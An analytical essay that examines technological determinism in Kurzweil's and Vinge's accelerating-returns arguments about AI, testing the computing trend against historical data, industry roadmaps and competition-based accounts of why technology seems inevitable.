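# Technological determinism in accelerating-returns arguments and its effect on AI strategy

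## Accelerating returns and technological determinism: the background

A number of computer scientists and futurists, most of them American, developed the accelerating-returns argument about artificial intelligence (AI) in the 1990s and early 2000s. They reasoned from the exponential growth of computing power that machines more intelligent than people would arrive within a few decades, whatever any person, company or state decided. Some of them advised well-meaning people to build the technology first, because they thought trying to stop it was pointless. This advice rests on a form of technological determinism, a view that historians and philosophers had disputed long before anyone applied it to AI.

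### Exponential growth and Moore's law

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by a constant factor in each unit of time. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) retold the story of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Each square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares together. The eleventh square takes 1,024 grains and the twenty-first about a million. Halfway across the board, the inventor has about 4 billion grains, roughly the yield of one large field. The whole board requires about 18 million trillion.

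People who live through such a process tend to overlook it at first. Kurzweil's example is the internet, which went from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s while the public noticed nothing. A decade later it grew at the same rate, from 20 million to 80 million nodes in two years, and the effect was obvious.

The best-known exponential trend in computing is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in the mid-1970s that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit doubled about every two years, and the chip industry later adopted that pace as a target. Kurzweil treated Moore's law as one case of a more general law. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide, but argued from the general law that computing would keep improving exponentially.

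### The law of accelerating returns and the singularity

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that technological progress builds on itself and so grows exponentially or faster. He described two feedback loops. In one, people use the best methods of each stage to create the next, as engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. In the other, a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money and talent, which increases the growth rate itself. He argued that when a particular method, such as shrinking transistors, reaches its limits, a different method replaces it and the growth continues. Kurzweil described biological evolution in the same way and considered technology a continuation of it.

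Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. If the first decade passes at twice that pace, it delivers 20 years' worth of progress, the second delivers 40, and the tenth delivers 10,240, for a total of 20,460 over the century. The arithmetic is sound, but the unit of progress is doubtful because a count of "paradigm shifts", unlike a count of transistors, depends on who draws up the list.

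The singularity, as used here, is the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence is created and change outruns human prediction. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the word this meaning in *Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He drew on an argument from the 1960s by the statistician I. J. Good. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine. The result would be what he called an "intelligence explosion". Vinge saw several routes to the singularity besides AI: computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

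Writers now usually use the term "superintelligence" for an intellect far beyond the best human minds. Vinge distinguished a weak kind, which thinks at a human level but much faster, from a strong kind, which also thinks better. He remarked that speeding up a dog's mind would probably not produce human insight, even after a thousand years of living as a dog.

Kurzweil and Vinge used the word singularity differently. Kurzweil meant a period of change so rapid that it breaks the continuity of history, during which people merge with their machines, though he conceded that the growth rates stay finite and there is no break in the strict mathematical sense. Vinge meant an event whose essential feature is superhuman intelligence. Accelerating change may or may not lead to that event, so an argument that establishes Kurzweil's singularity has not yet established Vinge's.

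The two men belonged to a fairly small circle of people who read and answered each other. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the computing power of the human brain and projected when machines would match it. The Extropians, a movement that formed in California in the late 1980s around the magazine *Extropy*, wanted technology to extend human life and intelligence without limit, and much of the early debate took place on their mailing list. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who wrote on that list, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about the singularity and make it go well. People with that aim called themselves Singularitarians.

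Critics came from the same industry. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* in 2000 for relinquishment, which meant deliberately giving up dangerous technologies. Kurzweil rejected this remedy, though he usually ended up defending Joy against people who thought the dangerous technologies were a century away. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, also attacked the whole outlook in 2000, calling it "cybernetic totalism".

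### What technological determinism means

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. A person can accept the first claim, about where technologies come from, without accepting the second, about what technologies do, and vice versa. The accelerating-returns argument relies mostly on the first claim.

The strong form of that claim is that technology follows a fixed path. The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, defended a version of it for the technology of production. He wrote that the steam-mill came after the hand-mill because technical progress has "one and only one grand avenue of advance", and that no society reaches nuclear power before it has mastered electricity. He explained this order by arguing that inventors can apply only the knowledge their age has and build only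 what its workshops can make. A useful steam engine, for example, was not possible until industry could cast large iron cylinders accurately, and even then James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton struggled to make the piston fit.

Heilbroner hedged this heavily. He called his evidence suggestive and disclaimed any timetable of future discoveries. A fixed order of inventions does not determine their dates. He also accepted that rewards and public policy influence which areas of technology advance. For example, manufacture with interchangeable parts failed to catch on in France and England for lack of government interest or market demand, then succeeded in the United States, where it had government support, there were no guild traditions to overcome, and labour was expensive. He recommended only a "soft determinism" about the influence of machines on social relations.

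That is close to the weak form, which holds that technology strongly constrains choice without dictating it. Communication scholars often call a similar division hard and soft determinism. *Organizing and reframing technological determinism* (Paragas and Lin, 2016) quotes a definition in which hard determinism treats technology as a necessary or sufficient condition of social change, and soft determinism treats it as a key factor that may help change happen.

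In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) wrote that a strong determinist about social effects has to believe that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition of all its patterns of life, and that technical change is the most important single source of social change. He found few thinkers willing to say so openly and thought the claim impossible to prove, since a society's conditions also shape its tools. One of his cases shows why he pursued the subject anyway. In the 1960s the Skolt Lapps, reindeer herders in northern Finland, adopted the snowmobile to speed up the annual roundup, and it had consequences they had not chosen. The herds shrank, possibly because the mechanised chase strained pregnant animals. The machines cost so much to buy and run that many families sold their stock and left herding, and a community of near equals quickly divided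 into winners and losers.

Winner used the term "technological drift" for the general pattern in which many innovations, each adopted for narrow reasons, add up to a result that nobody chose. Adopting a technology also creates obligations, which he discussed as the technological imperative. A society that wants cars, for example, must supply roads, fuel and repair shops. Winner thought that people could have foreseen and avoided many of drift's bad results. This distinguishes drift from a fixed path in a way that matters for policy, although drift can feel like fate to the people living through it.

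Most historians of technology reject the strong form. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection that he edited with Leo Marx, reported that historians who look closely at where technologies come from generally find social products, open to democratic control. One contributor, Bruce Bimber, separated three meanings of determinism:

- **Normative:** a society has let standards such as efficiency displace its political and ethical judgement, so that technology seems to run by itself.
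- **Unintended consequences:** technologies have effects that nobody foresaw or can fully control.
- **Nomological, or law-like:** technological causes produce social effects by something like a law, whatever people want.

According to *Does Technology Drive History?*, L. M. Sacasas's review of the collection on the blog The Frailest Thing, Bimber held that only the law-like meaning should be called technological determinism, and that a theory of history that met this standard would be implausible. Kurzweil presented accelerating returns as a law, whereas Vinge argued that governments could not stop AI because of the advantages each side would gain over its rivals, which is closer to the normative meaning. Treaties, prices and fear can affect a process driven by people's wish to win in a way that they cannot affect a law of nature.

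In another essay in the collection, Thomas Hughes proposed that large technical systems gain "momentum" as they mature, becoming harder for social pressure to shape and having more influence on society. If he is right, the weak form of determinism applies more to a technology the longer people wait to steer it.

Belief in determinism, which remains common in talk about AI, can have effects whether or not determinism is true. The historian G. Pascal Zachary observed in *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) that virtually every influential American who speaks about AI presents it as fundamentally out of control, although scholars of technology favour accounts in which society shapes technology. It is possible to reject determinism without going to the opposite extreme. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (2024),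 the technology researcher danah boyd defined determinism as "if x, then y" and recommended thinking in probabilities instead, with a new technology making some futures easier to reach and others harder.

### The argument in five steps

Put as plainly as possible, the accelerating-returns argument runs as follows.

1. The trend in computing continues regardless of events, including anyone's decisions.
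2. So superhuman AI will arrive. This is the inevitability claim.
3. So restraint is pointless, or harmful because it leaves the technology to others. This is the futility argument.
4. So the remaining choice is who builds the technology and how. From here it is a short way to the build-first argument, that well-meaning people should get there before the rest, and to the race argument, which applies the same thought to rival companies or states.
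5. The trend supplies a deadline for doing so.

Vinge set out nearly the whole chain of argument within a few pages. He pointed to the steady improvement of hardware, said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and argued that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He added that people were still free to set the initial conditions. But he hedged on the first step, continued hardware improvement, where Kurzweil was most confident. He described a world in which hardware levels off in the early 2000s because nobody can automate the design work, and the singularity never comes.

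Each step of the argument can fail separately. The trend may stall, or it may last only as long as companies choose to pay for it, in which case it depends on their decisions. Fast hardware may not be enough for superhuman AI, since somebody still has to find the right software, and Vinge expected that search to involve many false starts. Even if AI is certain to arrive, a delay might be worth having for the precautions it allows, just as medicine is worth having for the years it adds even though everyone dies. The build-first conclusion needs further premises, chiefly that the builders' good intentions will determine what the machine does and that one more competitor will not make the others hurry.

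The deadline fails if nobody knows how much computing power is enough. Vinge reports that at a 1992 workshop, some participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the smaller gap closes in about 20 years, around 2012, and the larger in about 66, around 2058. Choosing between these dates requires knowing how much a neuron computes, which the growth rate doesn't show. Most participants agreed with Moravec, who estimated that the hardware was ten to forty years away.

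The steps also depend on each other less than the word "so" suggests. Vinge's case for futility rests on competition, so it could hold even if Moore's law ended. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, reasoned similarly in 1947, without any data on transistor counts to cite. In a passage that Winner quotes, he wrote that suppressing the new field would only deliver it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". Refuting Kurzweil's law would therefore leave much of the argument for building first intact.

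### Arrival, date, form and effects

Disputes about inevitability often treat four predictions as one: that a technology will arrive, when it will arrive, what form it will take, and what effects it will have. One can come true without the others. Hero of Alexandria built a working steam device in antiquity, but his society used it as a toy, and the industrial revolution that people now associate with steam came many centuries later. Heilbroner made a similar distinction about the future society of the computer. He was sure it would need technicians and bureaucrats, but would not say whether capitalists or commissars would run it.

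The futurists also differed over the form superhuman intelligence would take and its effects. Vinge thought that people working closely with computers might reach it more easily than a pure AI project would. He wanted researchers to take that path seriously, although he could not promise that it was safer. He counted human extinction among the possible effects, while Kurzweil expected superhuman intelligences to seem like "transcendent servants" to people who declined enhancement. Even if both men were right that superhuman intelligence was coming, and about the decade, that would not settle which of these outcomes to expect.

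## How a smooth computing trend became evidence of inevitability

The accelerating-returns argument starts from the premise that computing improves at its own pace whatever else happens. Much of the evidence for that premise is a single chart. It plots how much computing a fixed sum buys each year on a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the amount by ten and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Kurzweil answered "Because I have a graph" when the host of Science Friday, an American radio programme, asked him why he had been right about the pace of AI and other experts had not.

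### The claim about wars and depressions

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that every point on his curves stood for "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and he found it remarkable that such chaotic processes produced such smooth trends. He expected recessions to continue without changing the long-term growth rate. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he addressed the hardest case, the Great Depression. He treated it as "a fairly weak cycle" on top of exponential economic growth, after which the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been anyway. This remark is about the whole economy, but it appears in his derivation of the growth of computing. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* (2024), he wrote that the growth of computation had been "smooth and steady" for 85 years "despite world wars and economic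 depressions".

Admirers went further. In STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), a talk at Stanford, the speaker saw "absolutely no coupling to the economy". The Long Now Foundation's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a summary of a lecture Kurzweil gave in San Francisco, says that the dot-com boom and bust of the 1990s did not cause even a blip in his curve of American e-commerce revenues.

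Kurzweil moved from this trend to a claim of inevitability in 2001, when he wrote of "the inevitable emergence of computers" that would match and then far exceed the human brain. A press profile, *Kurzweil's law* (2001), called the pace of change he described "unstoppable". According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, he treats the trend as proof that the singularity is "not just likely but inevitable". The reasoning is that if two world wars and the Great Depression could not change the trend, nothing people decide now will change it either.

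### The model behind the curve

Kurzweil also offered a small mathematical model to explain why the curve should persist. Let V be the power of computing (calculations per second per unit of cost), W the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t time. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = aW

He also assumed that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, because engineers use the computers they have to design the next ones:

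dW/dt = bV

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W₀e^(abt), and V grows exponentially with it. If ab is 0.23 per year, for example, computing power doubles every three years.

The data seemed to show something faster. Kurzweil found that computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. To account for the acceleration he brought in N, the money spent on computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially too, as N = N₀e^(gt). Knowledge then grows in proportion to spending multiplied by computing power:

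dW/dt = bNV = abN₀e^(gt)W

The growth rate of W was previously the constant ab. Now it is abN, so it doubles whenever spending doubles. The solution is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially (C is a constant):

W = C exp[(abN₀/g)e^(gt)]

The solution in the 2001 essay is wrong. It gives V as (c^(pt))^(qt), which equals c^(pqt²). That grows faster than an ordinary exponential but much more slowly than a double exponential. The version in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* is correct.

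The model has no variable for laws, treaties or changes of mind. The constants a and b are fixed, and spending, N, depends only on the date. The model therefore cannot show that computing is independent of what people decide, because Kurzweil built that assumption into it. Yet companies and governments decide what to spend. If N falls to zero, so does dW/dt, and computing power stops growing. If N stays constant, growth is exponential rather than double exponential. The model therefore suggests that a government could slow computing by limiting this spending.

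The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that knowledge grows in exact proportion to computing power. Kurzweil called this conservative, since separate innovations, such as a better circuit and a better algorithm, multiply each other's effects. He considered equations in which knowledge (W) grows as dW/dt = W^k with k greater than one, so that it reaches infinity at a finite date. He set them aside because matter and energy appear finite and the data fitted a double exponential. He did not consider values of k below one, which would describe a field where each advance makes the next one harder to find. With k equal to one half, knowledge eventually grows only as the square of time rather than exponentially.

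Telling these cases apart requires data, so the model itself is not evidence that the trend will last. The forecast only extrapolates from the series' past values. It leaves out the underlying causes and can fail if they change.

### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil accepted that every method of computing eventually reaches its limits. He described the life of each method as an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then rapid growth, then a levelling off as the method nears those limits. He counted five methods: the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census, relay machines, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. Growth in each sped up as the one before it levelled off, so the S-curves together form a continuing exponential. He expected the sixth method to be circuits built in three dimensions, perhaps out of carbon nanotubes.

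Kurzweil knew the usual objection that such curves level off, as the growth of rabbit populations in Australia does when food and space run out. He answered that innovation draws on a growing stock of tools and on the variety that human ingenuity and changing markets supply, which do not run out in the same way. He expected physical limits on computation to matter only in a couple of centuries. His answer leaves out money, which is a variable in his own equations, and spending on computers cannot outgrow the economy forever.

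The argument's weak point is that feedback explains why engineers get better at improving the method they have, but not why a successor should be ready when that method levels off. Computing made four such transitions in the twentieth century, but other industries have been less lucky. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* gave the example of aircraft. The fastest passenger plane, Concorde, and the fastest military one, the Blackbird, both went out of service without faster replacements, and the speed record for manned aircraft dates from 1976.

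In 2001 Kurzweil applied the law to "all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process", but in 2024 he stated it as a law about information technology. He could use the narrower version to exclude aircraft, but if they are excluded because they stopped improving, the law comes close to being a list of the fields that have not stalled yet.

### What a century-long chart can show

Kurzweil fitted a formula to 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. For a year y, it gives the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys as:

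10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

The exponent rises from 6 − 11, or −5, in 1900 to 20.4 − 11, or 9.4, in 2000. Computing therefore improved by 14.4 orders of magnitude, or powers of ten, over the century, and the chart has to fit that whole range on one page.

If all progress had stopped for five years somewhere in the first half of the century, computing power would have fallen behind by 5/3 of a doubling, at one doubling every three years. That is a factor of 2^(5/3), or about 3.2, which is half an order of magnitude. On a chart 14.4 centimetres tall, the curve would run five millimetres lower than it otherwise would. A reader could easily miss that gap, even though a five-year halt would matter a great deal to anyone considering a pause in AI.

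Scatter in the data makes such halts even harder to see. The chart has only 49 machines over a hundred years, so a five-year halt affects two or three dots. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) covers 253 computing devices and reports that estimates of early machines' performance differ by as much as a factor of three. The uncertainty about a single early machine can therefore be about as large as the effect of stopping the whole industry for five years.

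The later version of the chart, in Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer*, is no better suited to the purpose. It starts in 1939, after the First World War and almost all of the Depression, though Kurzweil adds that approximate figures for older machines extend the trend back to the 1880s. It also plots the best price-performance achieved, so a year in which one manufacturer improved and most got worse would count as progress.

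Even the shape of Kurzweil's curve changed between the 2001 and 2024 versions, with little effect on the argument. In 2001 he stressed that his machines lay on a line that bent upwards rather than a straight one, with computing power per dollar doubling every year. In 2024 he described the line as roughly straight and gave a doubling time of about sixteen months. Doubling every year from 2005 to 2023 would have multiplied computing power per dollar by about 260,000, but he reported an increase of about 11,200 times.

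Others put the recent pace lower. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, which defends Kurzweil's original plot and extends it to 2023, acknowledges that sober analyses find a doubling time of two to three years. Over a decade, doubling every sixteen months gives a gain of about 180 times, while doubling every thirty months gives 16 times. A policy meant to slow computing would be a success if it made that much difference, but the difference takes up only about one of the roughly 17 orders of magnitude on the 2024 chart.

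### Wars as customers for computers

Anyone who says that computing grew despite the wars assumes that the wars hindered it. The Second World War largely did the opposite. British codebreakers commissioned Colossus, an electronic machine, to help them read German messages, and the US Army paid for ENIAC, an early general-purpose electronic computer, to calculate artillery tables. Governments fighting for survival wanted faster calculation and spent freely to get it. Because the trend had this support, its survival through the war does not show how it would fare against opposition.

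Nordhaus found a sharp break in the trend at about this time. He measured computing performance back to clerks working with pencil and paper, and used a statistical test to estimate when the rate of improvement changed. His best estimate was 1944, though the data are not precise enough to rule out the years on either side. Before the 1940s, performance improved by around 3 per cent a year, much like productivity in the rest of the economy. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s had perhaps ten times the capability of a skilled clerk. After 1945, performance improved by an average of 45 per cent a year, compounded continuously, doubling about every eighteen months.

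These figures are hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's curve. His formula implies that $1,000 bought about 6,000 times as much computing in 1940 as in 1900. In Nordhaus's data, the median cost of a computation fell less than sixfold between the late nineteenth century and the 1940s. Some of the gap comes from method, since Nordhaus used typical devices and counted the cost of running them, while Kurzweil chose famous machines. Nordhaus also warned that his estimates for the years before 1945 are subject to large errors. But if he is even roughly right, the fast trend had not yet begun during the First World War and the Depression, so it could not have survived them. A smooth curve drawn through a long, nearly flat stretch followed by a steep one will look like gradual acceleration.

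The steep stretch was also uneven. In the 1970s the cost of computing fell by only about 22 per cent a year, so computing per dollar took a little over three years to double, which is slower than the pace Kurzweil gave for the first half of the century. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown, and Kurzweil's formula does not allow for it, because its doubling time only gets shorter.

The Depression is a fairer test than the war, because no government responded to it by ordering computers, but it is still an imperfect one, since research can continue when output falls. The economic historian Alexander Field has argued that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century in the United States, and that industrial laboratories employed many more scientists and engineers by the end of the decade. If he is right, the Depression put people out of work without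 doing much harm to the research that improves machines.

### Wartime production as a natural experiment

The war also offers a way to test whether the pace of improvement depends on how much people choose to buy. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft factories, proposed that the cost of making a plane falls predictably as the total number built rises. Economists have since found the same pattern in many products, but its cause is difficult to establish. Cheaper goods sell better, so falling costs may be raising output instead of the reverse. And when output grows exponentially, accumulated experience tracks time so closely that economists cannot statistically separate what a factory learned by producing from progress that would have come anyway.

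Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American military production to test whether experience lowers costs. Battlefield needs largely determined what the government ordered, so prices had little influence on demand. Orders also rose sharply, levelled off and then fell, which helped separate the effect of experience from that of time. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and dropped steeply by the following spring, while the labour needed for each car kept falling more or less continuously.

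The three researchers collected 152 monthly series on labour productivity in ships, aircraft and vehicles, data on falling unit costs for more than 500 military products, and price indices for ten categories of contract. Overall, they attributed about half of the fall in costs to production experience and half to a time trend independent of it. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reports a similar split.

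This result partly supports Kurzweil. Half of the improvement came with time, regardless of how many units the army ordered, which resembles the steady background progress he described. The other half depended on government orders. A state that can speed up a technology by buying more of it can presumably slow it by restricting demand, although the armoured car example suggests that costs may keep falling even after orders drop.

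The comparison has limits. Lafond and colleagues studied munitions over a few years, while Kurzweil's claim covers computers over a century. The effect of experience varied widely between products, and they could not use their data to separate learning on the factory floor from research that grew along with production. The time trend also depends on human decisions, because it includes any gains a factory made from discoveries in other industries, which somebody had to fund.

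### Accidental shocks and deliberate restraint

Even if Kurzweil's data are accurate and the curve never bent, it does not follow that progress in computing is inevitable, because none of the wars and recessions in that period was an attempt to stop computers from improving. In a recession, people have less money, but they have the same reasons to want faster machines and face no penalty for building them. A ban, a tax or a limit on chip sales changes those incentives directly. No major government tried to halt the progress of computing during the century that Kurzweil charted, so his chart cannot show whether such an attempt would succeed.

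Kurzweil's best reply, as the Long Now Foundation summarised it, is that nobody can know the fate of an individual project, but the combined behaviour of many projects is predictable in surprising detail. In 2001 he spoke of tens of thousands of projects advancing machine intelligence in small ways, with an economic justification for each advance. The statistics are sound. If 10,000 projects each have an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the expected number of successes is 1,000, and about 95 per cent of the time the actual number will be within 60 of that. Cancelling even a hundred projects barely changes the total.

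This explains well why the curve might be smooth, but the calculation works only if the projects succeed or fail independently. A law that halved every project's chance of success would cut the expected total to 500, and with so many projects, that drop would be as predictable as the original total. Kurzweil could answer that the Great Depression also affected every project at once, and computing kept improving. That is his most relevant evidence, but it is weak, because research grew during the Depression and Nordhaus found little progress before the 1940s.

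The later decades were also a weak test of the trend. Nordhaus pointed out that the huge gains in the last three decades of his data came in a relatively stable industry, in "the world's most stable country", and with a core design from 1946.

At a dinner after the 2005 lecture, according to the Long Now Foundation, Kurzweil predicted that strict American rules on stem-cell research would not slow the field's breakthroughs, because scientists could work overseas or find technical ways round the rules. Scientists can work overseas only if other countries allow the research, so his example concerns one state acting alone rather than several acting together.

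In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that people would have to "repeal capitalism" and every trace of economic competition to stop the progression. He overstates what restraint requires, since market economies routinely restrict particular products. He also admits that competition drives the trend. If so, the trend depends on what companies expect of their rivals and on the targets they set for themselves.

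## What keeps a computing trend going: targets, expectations and competition

Kurzweil attributed the growth of computing to the nature of technological evolution. Several people in the chip industry, and some who studied it, concluded instead that the trend lasted because companies knew about it and acted on it. Each company planned to meet the forecast because it expected its suppliers, customers and rivals to do the same. If they are right, growth was steady partly because companies worked to meet the forecast.

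### From forecast to timetable

Moore's law began as an observation about cost. In *Establishing Moore's Law*, Mollick (2006) explains that packing more components onto a chip spreads the price of the silicon over more of them, but makes it more likely that a defect will ruin the chip. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number of components. In 1965 Moore plotted five points, found that this number had doubled every year, and forecast that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. The forecast was quite accurate. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years.

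Some of the reputation of Moore's law comes from the way others presented it. Moore's 1975 chart included only chips near the limit of what factories could make, and he found none from 1965 to 1968. Robert Noyce, his Intel co-founder, reprinted the chart in *Science* in 1977 with a label that didn't mention this selection, so readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth. Mollick thinks the name has covered several different laws, one after another. Moore told Mollick he doubted anybody was planning a business around the 1975 forecast.

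By the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, was publishing a technology roadmap that set out what the industry had to achieve and by when. *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay on the technology writer Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, includes an account from the head of Rohm and Haas, a chemicals supplier, who said his company learned from the roadmap what performance its materials needed and by which date. Moore wrote in 1996 that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that did not keep up with the curve would fall behind.

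The process reinforces itself. The industry publishes a date for the next generation of chips. Companies that make lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, start developing products for that date, as do the suppliers of the chemicals the machines use. Computer manufacturers design products around chips they cannot yet buy. A chip maker that sees this invests too, because otherwise it will have nothing to sell when its customers are ready. The chips arrive roughly on time, and people trust the next forecast a little more.

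Expectations matter because no company can bring out a new generation of chips alone. Suppose a new lithography machine costs $1 billion to develop and earns $3 billion if the chemicals and the chip makers are ready for it, and nothing if they are not. The manufacturer should go ahead only if it thinks the chance that they will be ready is above one in three. At 20 per cent, it expects to lose $400 million. If a credible roadmap raises its estimate to 80 per cent, it expects to gain $1.4 billion, although neither the physics nor the costs have changed.

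The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that technological trajectories in general persist partly because engineers and their backers believe they will. In a passage that Mollick quotes, he complained that scholars treated the Moore's law pattern as "a natural trajectory" and left its causes unstudied. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, two Dutch scholars of innovation, described the same process from the researchers' side. Researchers promise a result to win support, sponsors and rivals begin to count on it, and the promise becomes a requirement that the researchers have to meet. Jaron Lanier also raised the possibility of self-fulfilling prophecy in his attack on the futurists.

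### How rivals enforced the pace

Companies would not keep to a timetable for long if they lost nothing by missing it. Mollick argues that Japanese competition made missing it expensive. Until the late 1970s, relatively few companies, nearly all of them American, made compatible memory chips. If most of them ran into technical trouble at once, the whole generation of chips came out late and nobody lost much.

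Between 1976 and 1979 Japan's trade ministry organised five electronics companies into research partnerships and paid 40 per cent of the cost, about a quarter of a billion dollars. The next generation of memory chips held 64 kilobits. Most American manufacturers tried to build them with new techniques that would also prepare them for the generation after, and met delays. The Japanese companies improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Production costs fell steeply with volume, so the first companies to sell could undercut later ones. By 1983 Japanese companies controlled three quarters of the world market for these chips. Mollick concluded that innovating faster than the industry's trend had become as dangerous as falling behind it.

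A decision by a ministry in Tokyo contributed a good deal to this competitive pressure, though the pressure must have seemed impersonal to an American chip maker in 1983.

The history of hard disks shows that a pace chosen by a company can look like a natural trend for decades. According to The Technium, IBM raised the density of its disks by about 25 per cent a year from 1956 to 1991. It owned the patents, and that rate kept it comfortably profitable. Competitors with smaller disks then began improving faster, and in 1990 IBM ordered a pace of 60 per cent a year. By the late 1990s the industry was exceeding 100 per cent. Anyone who plotted disk density in 1985 would have seen nearly thirty years of steady exponential growth, and could easily have thought that the physics of magnetic storage set the rate, when IBM had chosen it for business reasons.

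### Trends older than their targets

Kurzweil rejected the self-fulfilling account. In his 2001 essay he quoted Randy Isaac, head of basic science at IBM, who regarded Moore's law as "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil answered that Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, the fifth of his five computing methods, whereas the exponential growth went back to the machines of the 1890 census, whose makers had no roadmap to follow.

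Kelly agreed and gave two more examples. The exponential growth of magnetic storage began almost a decade before Moore's article. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves for the falling cost of DNA sequencing, his reviewers said they knew of no evidence for such a fall, and people who did not believe in the trend cannot have been aiming for it.

Even on Nordhaus's figures, which put the start of rapid growth in the 1940s, computing had been improving quickly for about twenty years before Moore drew his first chart. This is a good reason to doubt that targets explain the whole trend, but a target that had no part in starting a trend can still keep it going later, when each step costs more and requires more companies to coordinate. Rivalry could have driven progress in the years before anyone measured it, since companies can fear their competitors without having seen a curve.

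Kelly also argued that if belief were what drove exponential improvement, it should work equally well in every technology. Investors would have loved solar panels and batteries to improve like chips, yet he found no such exponential improvement. Solar power is now a poor example, because the price of solar modules fell by roughly nine tenths during the 2010s, after governments in Germany, China and elsewhere had subsidised buyers and factories. His explanation of why chips did so well is more convincing. Shrinking a circuit makes it faster and cheaper, and also makes it use less power. Few technologies have this advantage, and no roadmap could have made passenger aircraft improve at the same rate.

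Some historians think determinism is partly right. Ceruzzi (2005) argued in *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism* that the regular progress of chips was a reason for his colleagues not to dismiss the idea out of hand. Misa (2019) looked for a middle ground, in which social and economic structures foster certain technologies and not others. He treated Moore's law as specific to the years 1975 to 2005.

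Kelly conceded more than his title suggests. He thought people had little influence over Moore's law "other than its doubling period", which money and regulation can change. In one of his examples, Larry Roberts, a designer of the early internet, found that the cost of sending data halved every 79 months before the United States deregulated telecommunications in about 1993. Once fibre-optic cable was in place and companies could compete, it halved every 12 months. A thousandfold improvement takes about ten halvings, or 66 years at the first rate and 10 at the second.

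Kelly also imagined a conspiracy to end Moore's law by announcing that it was over. He thought it would fail because a single "maverick" who pushed ahead would start the race again. This is plausible if companies invest to beat each other, since a maverick who can manage alone has a strong incentive to go ahead and take the whole market. But a maverick would be stuck if companies invest only because they expect the others to be ready, like the lithography company whose customers have stopped investing. The chip industry contained both situations, and Kelly's argument covers only the first.

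### Dafoe's account of competition

Rivalry can also explain why technology might look autonomous over centuries. The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed such an explanation in research published in 2015. He restated it in a 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

Dafoe started from a disagreement between two groups of scholars. Those who study inventions close up, through interviews and archives, find people arguing and choosing, and conclude that society shapes technology. Davis (2021) takes this view of AI in *Whose Singularity?*, arguing that human agendas always drive technological development. Scholars who study long periods find patterns that nobody seems to have chosen, such as the tendency of later societies to use more energy. Dafoe thought both groups could be right at their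 own scale. He thought the second group had found real patterns that still needed a mechanism, like somebody who notices that the tides follow the moon before anyone can explain why.

Dafoe's mechanism is selection through economic and military competition. Most groups are free to ignore a new technology until one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger. The others then come under pressure to adopt it too, and those that refuse tend to lose resources to those that adopt it. Dafoe argues that this competition "forces us through" the door that critics of determinism say technology only opens.

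Actual defeats can be rare because people anticipate them. Governments and companies adopt technologies they think rivals would otherwise use against them, just as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash. People choose every step in this process, but it looks autonomous because those who choose differently end up with less influence over what happens next.

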